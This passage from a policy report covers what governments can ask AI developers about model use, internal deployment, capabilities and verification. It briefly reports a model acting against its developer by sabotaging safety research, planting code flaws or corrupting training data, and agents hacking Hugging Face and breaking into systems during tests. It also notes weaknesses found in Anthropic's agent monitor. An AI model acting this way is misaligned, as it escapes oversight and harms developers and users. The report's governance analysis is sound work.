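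Both can be true, because Gallup counted people and OpenAI counted messages. Suppose that 100 people each send 100 messages, and that 33 of them each send six messages to the chatbot as a companion:

33 × 6 = 198 messages out of 10,000, or about 2%

A third of the people have used the chatbot as a companion, but only one message in fifty is for companionship. The two studies also differ because OpenAI's excludes the 15- to 17-year-olds whom Gallup included, and young people may use companion apps from other companies. The number of people matters more to a child-protection agency than the share of messages, and a developer that reported only message shares could make companionship look negligible.

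Survey respondents forget things and may not agree on what counts as a companion. Chatterji and colleagues mention bias in self-reports as a reason for studying messages.

Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* uses ChatGPT conversations from July 2025 to June 2026 that a panel of 73,852 people in the United States agreed to share. It therefore doesn't rely on the company's sampling or on people's memories. The researchers analysed 3.4 million conversations from the adults on the panel, and a language model chose the main subject of each from a list of 28.

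Health was the largest subject, at 10.2% of conversations. OpenAI's topic categories could not show this because they split health among practical guidance, information and other headings. The share rose to 22% when a classifier counted any health content, including emotional support. Nearly half the panel had at least one conversation with health as the main or a secondary subject.

Emotional support made up 20% of that wider group of health conversations, or about 4.4% of all conversations. This is more than twice the 1.9% that OpenAI reported for relationships and personal reflection. The categories, periods and samples differ, so the difference doesn't show that OpenAI undercounted. But a regulator with only OpenAI's figure would have thought the use was rarer than it may be.

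The Rutgers panel is also an imperfect check, because everyone in it volunteered, and people planning a crime or ashamed of a conversation would be less likely to join. It covers only one chatbot in one country. Its main value is that people with no stake in the answer chose the categories.

Anthropic took a third approach for the June report, matching about 9,700 survey responses with samples of the same people's sessions. Respondents tended to think that AI could do more of their work than Anthropic's usage records for their occupation suggested. One explanation Anthropic offers is that the survey disproportionately reached heavy users of AI. Only 12% of the linked respondents were women, which is another reason not to generalise from this sample.

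#### How unusual these disclosures are

Most developers publish much less than Anthropic and OpenAI. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores companies out of 100 on what they disclose about their models. In the 2025 edition the average score fell to about 40, from 58 the year before. The areas in which companies disclosed least included training data, computation, and what happens after release, including how people use the models and with what effects.

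None of the laws described earlier requires a developer to publish figures like those in Signals or the Economic Index, and either company could stop publishing them. A government that relied on these figures would also know far more about two firms' customers than about other developers' customers.

### What developers do with their own models

The company that makes an advanced model is one of its heaviest users, but studies of customers' conversations reveal little about that use. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) compared the hours worked by the company's staff with those worked by its interactive AI agents. By August 2026, the agents worked six times as many hours as the employees. Even staff outside technical roles would have needed half the working week to read everything their agents produced, so employees have begun building tools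 to keep track of the agents.

Developers can also start using a model internally well before the public hears of it. Anthropic's staff had wide access to Claude Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company announced it. Developers normally write a statement of intended use for a release, so one would not have told officials about those weeks. Even after release, the statement may honestly omit internal use, because developers write model cards to tell customers what the product is good for. In its card for Gemini 3.7 Flash, Google recommends the model for coding and enterprise workflows, but a reader can't tell from that list whether Google uses the model to help train the next one.

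Developers' internal use of their own models deserves attention even if no customer is involved. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) describe how a model that acted against its developer's intentions, or that an attacker had tampered with, could distort safety research, plant flaws in the company's code or corrupt the training data for later models. A fault in that data could affect everyone who uses the next model, far more people than a mistake in one customer's tax return would.

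#### The European wording

Measure 7.1 of the EU Code of Practice, which Charnock and colleagues quote, requires developers to explain in their model reports how the model "has been used and is expected to be used". The explanation must cover the model's use in developing, overseeing or evaluating models.

Asking how a model has been used and how the developer expects it to be used is better than asking about intended uses, as the code's documentation form does. The developer can answer the part about past use from its records. If it writes the report just before release, nearly all of that use will be internal, apart from whatever a few early partners have done, so the answer will include information that a statement for customers would omit. A year later, officials can compare the developer's expectations with actual use.

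However, Charnock and colleagues point out that the code doesn't specify what information about internal use the explanation should contain. "We have used the model for research and engineering" would be accurate for almost any company, so an official would learn almost nothing from it.

#### More specific questions

Charnock and colleagues suggest questions under four headings: capabilities, usage, safety measures and governance. They apply the questions to any model that does sensitive work inside the company, such as research, generating training data or maintaining important infrastructure, even if customers can buy the same model. There are three questions about usage:

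- What kinds of task does the company give its models, for example coding, evaluating other models or generating training data?
- How long do the models generally work without a person steering them: seconds, minutes, hours or days?
- What proportion of changes to the system that trains its most advanced models does a human expert review, and how?

A hypothetical answer shows why these details matter. A company might reply that its models write code and training data and generally work for three hours at a time, and that experts review 40% of the models' changes. An official would then want to know what happens to the other 60%.

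Charnock and colleagues also choose four questions for companies that can't answer everything. These cover human review, the behaviour that the company monitors, its safety measures, and how internal models' abilities differ from those of public ones. Charnock and colleagues leave out the question about tasks, which seems a mistake, because the proportion of changes that experts review is hard to interpret without knowing what the models do. Naming the main tasks would also take only a few lines and reveal little that competitors couldn't guess.

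One proposal would have companies report on their internal use of models every 90 days, or sooner if that use changes significantly. Companies should report a new use in sensitive work even when they believe that their existing safety case, the argument that the model is safe enough, already covers it. Those proposing this acknowledge that such changes may be frequent and that companies might rush the reports. The 90-day limit would still have an advantage over reports tied to releases, because a company can use a model internally for months without releasing anything.

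#### Secrecy and proof

Companies might object mainly because describing where models fit into the training process could help competitors, and because admitting that models work with little supervision could attract criticism from the public or regulators.

Charnock and colleagues answer the first objection by saying that companies can publish a short summary and give the details to regulators or trusted outside evaluators. They point out that companies already publish some of this information. OpenAI has said that its researchers used Codex to monitor and debug the training of new Codex versions, and Anthropic has reported that Mythos Preview made its staff about four times as productive on average. This reply is convincing, because a competitor would probably gain little from a disclosure such as "we use models to generate training data" when most of the industry does the same.

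Their reply to the second objection is weaker. They accept that confidentiality can't stop a regulator from disliking what it reads, but argue that companies benefit from finding problems early. That is true of problems the company wants to fix. But a company that has decided to let its models work for days without review, because its rivals do, may see only the risk that the regulator will tell it to stop. It would have a reason to answer vaguely, and the regulator would need the power to ask again.

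Checking the answers is also difficult. Outsiders can buy access to a public model and test it, but they can't watch what happens inside a company. Charnock and colleagues think that developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because California makes large developers publish safety frameworks that people can later judge them against. But a framework describes procedures, so people couldn't use it to discover that a company that claimed to review 90% of changes actually reviewed 50%.

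Access for outside evaluators is more promising. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, access to their most capable internal models for a published risk report. A METR employee also spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new weaknesses. An evaluator with that kind of access could sample recent changes to the training system and count how many a person had reviewed.

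#### A proposal for the United States

AI developers already send California summaries of the risks from internal use, but these can leave out uses that the company considers safe. In October 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* that the proposal would let the federal government see that work in more detail while a task force under Jay Clayton shapes the government's relationship with developers.

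This would complement the executive order of June 2026, under which officials may test a finished model before its wider release. Such a test can't show how much of the model was built by earlier models, or whether anyone checked their work. A disclosure rule limited to the development of new models would not cover other internal uses, such as the sales and contract work that Wilmers and colleagues describe at Anthropic. Those uses are less likely to affect the safety of the next model, so starting with development is sensible.

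## Questions a developer can answer and a regulator can check

People who write about AI regulation disagree over what to ask and whom to ask. Some would regulate uses, so they would direct most questions to the hospitals, banks and employers that use models. Others would ask developers what their models can do, because a dangerous use can appear anywhere.

### Uses or capabilities

In *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, Matt Perault (2025) of Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that invests in AI startups, argues for regulating uses. Perault points out that the law punishes a person who attacks someone with a hammer but doesn't dictate how companies make hammers. Lawmakers likewise left the internet's basic protocols alone and regulated the websites and browsers built on them. Fraud and discrimination are already illegal, with or without AI. Perault thinks prosecutors may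 need technical training and agencies may need to share information, but that neither requires new rules for developers.

a16z's *A Guide to Crafting a Liability Regime* calls regulating development "a bank shot". If a government wants less fraud, it can prosecute fraudsters. Asking everyone who builds a useful tool to assess whether a fraudster might use it is a roundabout way to the same goal, and startups can afford such assessments less easily than large companies can. Arthur Mensch, who heads the French AI developer Mistral, made a similar argument in 2023, while the EU was negotiating the AI Act. "We cannot regulate an engine devoid of usage," he wrote, in a passage that Willison quotes on his blog. Mensch compared models to the programming language C, which nobody regulates even though people write malware in it.

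One reason to ask about capabilities is that uses are hard to list. Jeremie Harris, co-founder of the AI security company Gladstone AI, told a committee of Canada's parliament that "no one, technically, can count the full range of end-use applications" of a tool like ChatGPT, according to openparliament.ca. He called regulating it one use at a time a "losing game of whac-a-mole". Harris applied this argument only to the more extreme risks, some of which he thinks come from the model itself.

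Ball adds that new abilities appear first in the most advanced models, which only a few companies build, so questioning those companies gives the government a "preview" of what far more people will soon be able to do. He expected an ability that was expensive in 2025 to cost about a tenth as much within a year.

The comparison with hammers is weak for the worst dangers. A hammer doesn't give its owner any new skill, whereas Claude Mythos Preview produced a working attack overnight for engineers with no security training. Prosecuting the attacker afterwards does little for a hospital that has lost its records, and it may be impossible if the attacker lives abroad. But capability questions leave gaps too. According to a commentary in Fortune (2026), tests would have to anticipate every harmful task, every tool and every setting, including tools that don't exist yet, which is "practically impossible".

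Despite their opposing slogans, the two sides agree that fraud should be punished and that developers should disclose something about their models. Even a16z, a leading advocate of regulating uses, now lists a national standard for "AI model transparency" among the nine goals in *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation*.

The underlying disagreement is about whether some harms are so large or sudden that a government must learn of the danger before anyone causes them. People who expect AI-assisted crime to resemble ordinary fraud will think prosecution is enough, while people who expect a single misuse to kill thousands will not.

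They also disagree about cost. Perault fears that rules on development will burden startups with compliance work. Hyperdimensional's *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation* quotes the opposite view, that regulating only by use sounds friendlier to markets but often covers far more. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) explains that use-based regulation can also hurt developers, because fewer businesses will buy AI if every business that uses it has to pay for compliance.

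Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the company instead of its models or their uses. They criticise thresholds based on training computation, partly because o1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, outperformed many larger models at coding and mathematics even though its training almost certainly used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. They suggest basing the duties on something like a company's annual spending on AI research. California's expert group gave contrary advice. According to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025), the group warned that thresholds based on features of the developer, such as its number of employees, could overlook important companies.

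Whatever the threshold, questions addressed to the company can cover unreleased models and internal use, which a form about one product would miss. Regulators also need answers from customers. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) recommends that regulators consider "the entire risk chain for a use case". For a model used in a hospital, an official needs to ask the developer how often it got doses wrong in tests, and ask the hospital whether a pharmacist checks the doses.

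### Five forms of question

Most questions that governments ask developers take one of five forms, and developers can evade each form in a different way.

| Question | What it reveals | What it misses | How a developer can evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is it for? | The developer's plans and chosen customers | Uses nobody planned | Answer so broadly that the answer excludes nothing |
| What is it not for? | Dangers the developer has considered | Whether customers obey | Repeat the criminal law, or forbid a use and ignore it |
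| Which sectors use it? | Which regulators should take an interest | What people do within each sector | Put awkward customers under "other", or count only one product |
| What can it do? | Dangers that nobody has exploited yet | Whether anyone will exploit them, and abilities nobody tested | Test half-heartedly |
| What has changed since the last report? | New abilities, customers and safeguards | Dangers that were there from the start | Split a large change into small ones |

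A developer can easily write a prohibition, so "What is it not for?" is much more informative when the developer must also report how often customers broke the rule and how it responded. The question about sectors needs a limit on the size of the "other" category. If a developer reports that 3% of use comes from health customers and 20% from "other", the true share for health could be anything from 3% to 23%.

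Asking what has changed is probably the best use of an official's time, because it directs attention to what is new. But suppose that a developer must report any test score that has risen by more than 10% since the previous version. It releases six updates, each of which raises the score by 9%:

1.09⁶ ≈ 1.68

The score has risen by 68%, and the developer has reported nothing. The developer needn't have intended this, since developers adjust their models almost weekly, according to Ball. The remedy is to compare each version with the last one that officials examined, however many updates have come out since.

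Officials also have to decide how specific to make their questions. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) compares broad principles with specific rules. Rules are easier to enforce, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt better but leave companies less certain about what to do. The paper recommends starting mostly with principles, closely supervising how companies apply them, and adding rules as knowledge improves.

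A questionnaire can combine rule-like questions with ones that work more like principles. "What share of sessions came from health customers?" is rule-like, and its answer is a number. "Describe any use that a health regulator would want to know about" is more like a principle, and could reveal a use that the form's designers never imagined. But it lets the company decide what a regulator would want to know, so it works badly alone.

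### A questionnaire for a coding assistant

The following example describes an invented company that sells a coding assistant as an online service. Its answers and all the figures are also invented, and the example is not an official form.

| Question | Weak answer | Strong answer | Evidence attached | Confidence | Event that triggers an update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is it for? | "Coding and general assistance" | "Writing and repairing business software. We sell mainly to software firms and banks. Our own staff use it to write training code." | Sales material; summary of training tasks | High | The company starts selling to a new industry |
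| What is it not for? | "Anything illegal or contrary to our terms" | "Software that controls medical devices. We found 40 customers doing this last quarter and closed 31 of the accounts." | Terms; enforcement records | Medium, because some customers don't let us keep their data | More than 80 customers break the same rule in a quarter |
| Which sectors use it? | "Customers in many industries" | "Software 61% of sessions, finance 14%, health 4%, other 9%, unknown 12%" | Monthly counts; method of classification | High for direct customers, low for resellers' customers | A regulated sector's share doubles |
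| What can it do? | "It scores well on benchmarks. We found no dangerous capability." | "Without safeguards, it turned 12 of 50 known software flaws into working attacks." | Full test records, with the time and computation spent | High that it can do this, low that it can do no more | It succeeds with 20 of 50 similar flaws |
| What has changed since the last report? | "Better performance and reliability" | "It can work for eight hours without approval, up from one. Sessions unrelated to coding rose from 9% to 17%." | Release notes; both sets of usage counts | High | The time it can work without approval doubles |

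The strong answers aren't much longer than the weak ones, but nearly all of them contain something an official could check and find false, such as a number or a named customer group. They also admit weaknesses. A company that reports closing 31 of 40 accounts invites a question about the other nine, and officials should treat that candour as a reason to trust the form. If they punish it, the company will give vague answers next time, such as "contrary to our terms".

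Confidence needs its own column because a test can establish that a model has an ability without establishing the limits of that ability. Twelve successful attacks prove that the model can attack software, but a better tester might succeed where the other 38 attempts failed.

The trigger in the fourth row has to allow for luck. Suppose the model's underlying success rate stays at 24% and the company tests it on 50 new flaws of similar difficulty. The model would still succeed on 15 or more about one time in five, so a trigger of 15 would produce many false alarms. It would succeed on 20 or more only about one time in a hundred, but a trigger that high could leave a real, moderate improvement unreported until the next regular form.

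A trigger can also be too narrow. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that SB 53 did not cover a hack involving OpenAI, and that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, considers this a mistake. None of the triggers in the table would have covered an assistant that broke into another company's computers during a test. The form would need another trigger that applies whenever the model gains access that nobody authorised.

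### Checking the answers

Marketing is the easiest thing to check. If a company says its assistant isn't intended for medical devices, an official can read its advertisements and customer stories in an afternoon. If any of them show the assistant being used with a heart monitor, the official has good reason to ask again. But companies rarely advertise the uses that worry regulators most, so marketing that matches a company's answer is only weak evidence for it.

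Officials can use usage data to check a developer's answer about sectors, especially if they compare it with other records. A developer that reports 4% of sessions from health customers should be able to show invoices that roughly match, allowing for customers that pay a lot and use little. If three of its ten largest customers were hospital chains, the developer would need to explain the low figure.

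Officials can check claims about capabilities by asking for the original test records and examining a random sample. Suppose a company submits 200 records, of which 20 are misleading, perhaps because testers gave up early. An official who examines 10 of the 200 has a 66% chance of finding at least one misleading record. Examining 30 raises the chance to about 97%. The sample can't reveal tests the company left out, so the company should also have to list every test it started.

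Officials with direct access to the model can check whether the company's tests were hard enough by trying methods the company didn't use. This access helps little with the first three questions on the form.

#### Outside assessors

Governments that lack the staff to do this work can rely on outside assessors. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines an audit as rigorous verification of a developer's safety and security claims by a third party with "deep, secure access to non-public information". It proposes four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit of a system to continuous verification designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. According to the paper, even the best current assessments lack features that are standard in older industries, such as extensive use of a company's private records.

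An assessor also needs money. METR investigated an incident in which OpenAI's agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that the investigation used about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models, which OpenAI provided for free. The model METR used came from the same family as one that took part in the attack. This doesn't show that METR's findings were wrong, and investigators often need the cooperation of the company they investigate. But OpenAI could have refused to provide the access, and METR might then have had to do a smaller investigation. A levy on all large developers, paid into a common fund, would remove assessors' dependence on such help.

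In September 2026, Governor Newsom signed two California laws on assessors (StateScoop, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, 2026). SB 813 sets up a system of approved "independent verification organizations", and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, notes that neither law requires developers to be audited. If someone later sues a company over harm from its AI, a court may consider a voluntary audit under SB 813, but the audit doesn't decide the case. The register doesn't start until 2029.

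Ball proposed a stronger incentive, which was to protect developers from lawsuits over their customers' misuse if they chose supervision by an approved private body. Several such bodies would compete, which could improve their methods but could also lead them to attract clients by being lenient. To prevent this, Ball would have the government authorise and oversee them. Officials would still need to understand the work well enough to recognise a lenient auditor. Johnson (2026), in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, reports that dozens of countries want mandatory audits, while lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls.

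#### Interviews with staff

Employees know things that government forms don't cover. In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) recommend that a US government agency regularly interview employees of frontier developers, as agencies do in aviation and nuclear security. They also recommend placing auditors permanently inside some companies, like the resident inspectors at nuclear plants, and running a hotline with trained staff. In one of their scenarios, worried employees could warn the government about a dangerous system but don't know whom to contact.

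Regular interviews have an advantage over a hotline because if an agency talks to 20 people at each company every six months, nobody stands out for having talked. An engineer could mention in passing that the testers had two days for work that the company described as thorough on its form.

Employees will speak less freely if they fear losing their jobs. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) reports that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed its whistleblower protections to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The protections are therefore poorly suited to questions about use, for which sales and support staff are often the best witnesses. For example, a salesperson who knows that the company is quietly selling its coding assistant to makers of medical devices would probably not be covered,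 though California's general whistleblower law might help.

### "Trust but verify" in California

The slogan for California's approach to verification, "trust but verify", comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the expert group wrote for the governor. In November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, published *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to put that approach into practice.

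Singer and colleagues write that governments may get stuck with bad rules if they act before they understand AI, but people may get hurt if governments wait for evidence. SB 53 is meant to produce that evidence. It lets companies design their own safety practices, because they have most of the expertise, but requires them to disclose the reasons behind those practices. Government bodies can then verify what the companies claim. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) had earlier called the law a blueprint for "evidence-generating transparency measures".

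On verification, Singer and colleagues find that California's law is a critical first step, but that the state still has to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem", the organisations and people able to test a company's claims. They say the state must also make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. They identify early choices that will shape the system for years, including which companies it covers, how detailed their safety frameworks must be, and how officials sort incident reports by urgency. These choices matter outside California too, because New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the laws.

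Others are more critical of the "verify" half. Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has "no systematic way to verify compliance" and that enforcement depends on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) notes that the law gives no single body the job of regulating developers. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for disclosures.

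ARI's criticism is largely right about current law. The state can punish some false claims but has no routine way to discover them. An official who reads that a developer tested its model "extensively" can look for contradictions in other public documents, but otherwise depends on somebody inside the company to report the problem.

Eight days after the Carnegie study, California published recommendations that would fill much of this gap. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarises them. The state would set baseline standards itself, and independent testers would verify that companies comply during training, development and deployment. Officials could order a company to shut down a dangerous model in an emergency and limit the use of AI to design its own successors. Moses points out that ordinary California bills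 usually take effect the following January, so most of these proposals could take a year or more to become binding.

### Penalties for false answers

The EU can impose much larger penalties than California. It can fine a developer for intentionally or negligently giving an incorrect, incomplete or misleading reply to a formal request. A developer may let its lawyers answer, but it remains responsible for what they write.

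SB 53, as the California Legislature passed it, penalizes only large developers. Its ban on false statements doesn't apply to statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. The ban also doesn't cover intended uses, so if a developer's report described them falsely, the attorney general would have to argue that the report doesn't meet the law's other requirements, or use general laws against deceiving consumers.

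Ignoring the difference between euros and dollars, a company with annual revenue of 50 billion would face a maximum European fine of 1.5 billion, or 3% of turnover. The maximum Californian penalty for one violation would be 1 million, about ten minutes of its revenue. Even so, a public finding that the company had lied could drive customers away, which may worry it more than the fine.

Since every list of uses has gaps, incomplete answers are harder to punish than false ones. It would be fair to fine the coding assistant's maker for writing "high confidence" beside a figure that its own records contradicted, or for leaving out a use that appeared in its sales presentations. Regulators can more easily tell honest gaps from dishonest ones if developers have to state their confidence and evidence on the form.

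### Forced speech

In the United States, a company can also object that a disclosure law violates its right to free speech, because the First Amendment limits laws that force speech as well as laws that restrict it. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Zauderer* (1985), courts usually uphold a law that requires a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about what it sells, if the law reasonably serves a public interest and isn't too burdensome. Courts are much stricter about laws that make a company express an opinion on a disputed subject.

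Two 2024 decisions from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, show where the difference can lie. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the court ruled against a state law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. California later agreed not to enforce that part of the law. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, the court ruled against a requirement that companies assess whether their online services could expose children to harmful material. The companies would have given those assessments to the attorney general in confidence, so keeping answers secret doesn't remove the objection.

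These decisions suggest that some questions about AI models are legally safer than others. A company can answer "How many sessions came from hospitals?" or "What score did the model get?" with facts. Answering "Which misuses are foreseeable, and how serious are they?" requires a judgement, and a company could compare that question to the assessments in *NetChoice*. A government could reply that a model's ability to attack computers is less a matter of opinion than whether a video harms a child.

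SB 53 avoids part of the problem by requiring companies to explain whether and how they assess catastrophic risks. A company that does very little assessment can comply by saying so. This probably makes the law easier to defend in court but the disclosures less informative than if the law required a particular assessment.

xAI has already challenged another California disclosure law, AB 2013, which requires AI developers to publish a summary of their training data. It sued in December 2025, arguing among other things that the law compels speech. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued. This was not a final ruling, and it may not carry over to assessments of misuse, which are less factual than a summary of data.

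The federal government may bring its own cases. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and told the Commerce Department to identify any that might force developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. Moses reports that California's laws are among the task force's targets. A developer that objects to a state's questions may therefore have federal support, even though federal officials once planned to ask many of the same questions.

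### Who reads the reports

An agency can collect good answers and do nothing with them. The Stanford analysis credits SB 53 for requiring a lot of disclosure, but finds no provision in the law for checking that anyone understands what companies disclose. According to Inside Global Tech's summary, California's expert group had already warned that it could be difficult to give officials enough resources to monitor incident reports.

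The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) argues that vague definitions produce so many reports that officials may miss the serious ones. It adds that an agency can collect reports and still lack the people and procedures to respond. The forum represents Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, which would all benefit from narrower reporting duties. The warning is still sensible, because an office that receives 500 notices of trivial new uses could easily overlook one about hospital equipment.

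For the largest developers, reading is not the main problem. Suppose that ten companies each submit six reports a year, and that each report has 200 pages:

10 × 6 × 200 = 12,000 pages

At 30 pages an hour, one person could read all the reports in 400 hours, or ten working weeks. Following them up takes longer. If each report raises five serious questions that each take an expert two days, the work comes to 600 days a year, or nearly three full-time experts. That is a small team by the standards of most regulators, but it has to include people who can read a test record and notice what is missing. A law with a lower threshold, like the EU's, would require many more experts.

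Officials can design the form to reduce the work for its readers. If every developer reports usage by the same list of sectors, software can flag any sector whose share has doubled and send that figure to the right regulator. Each question should also have a named office that will act on the answer, and the government can drop any question that no office wants.

Finding the experts is harder. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe the government's "dearth of technical expertise" in this field, and Schuett and colleagues call for regulators to build capacity urgently. Regulators have to compete for staff with the companies they supervise. One person who worked on the Carnegie study has since joined California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives developers' incident reports. Another has joined Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group now works for OpenAI.
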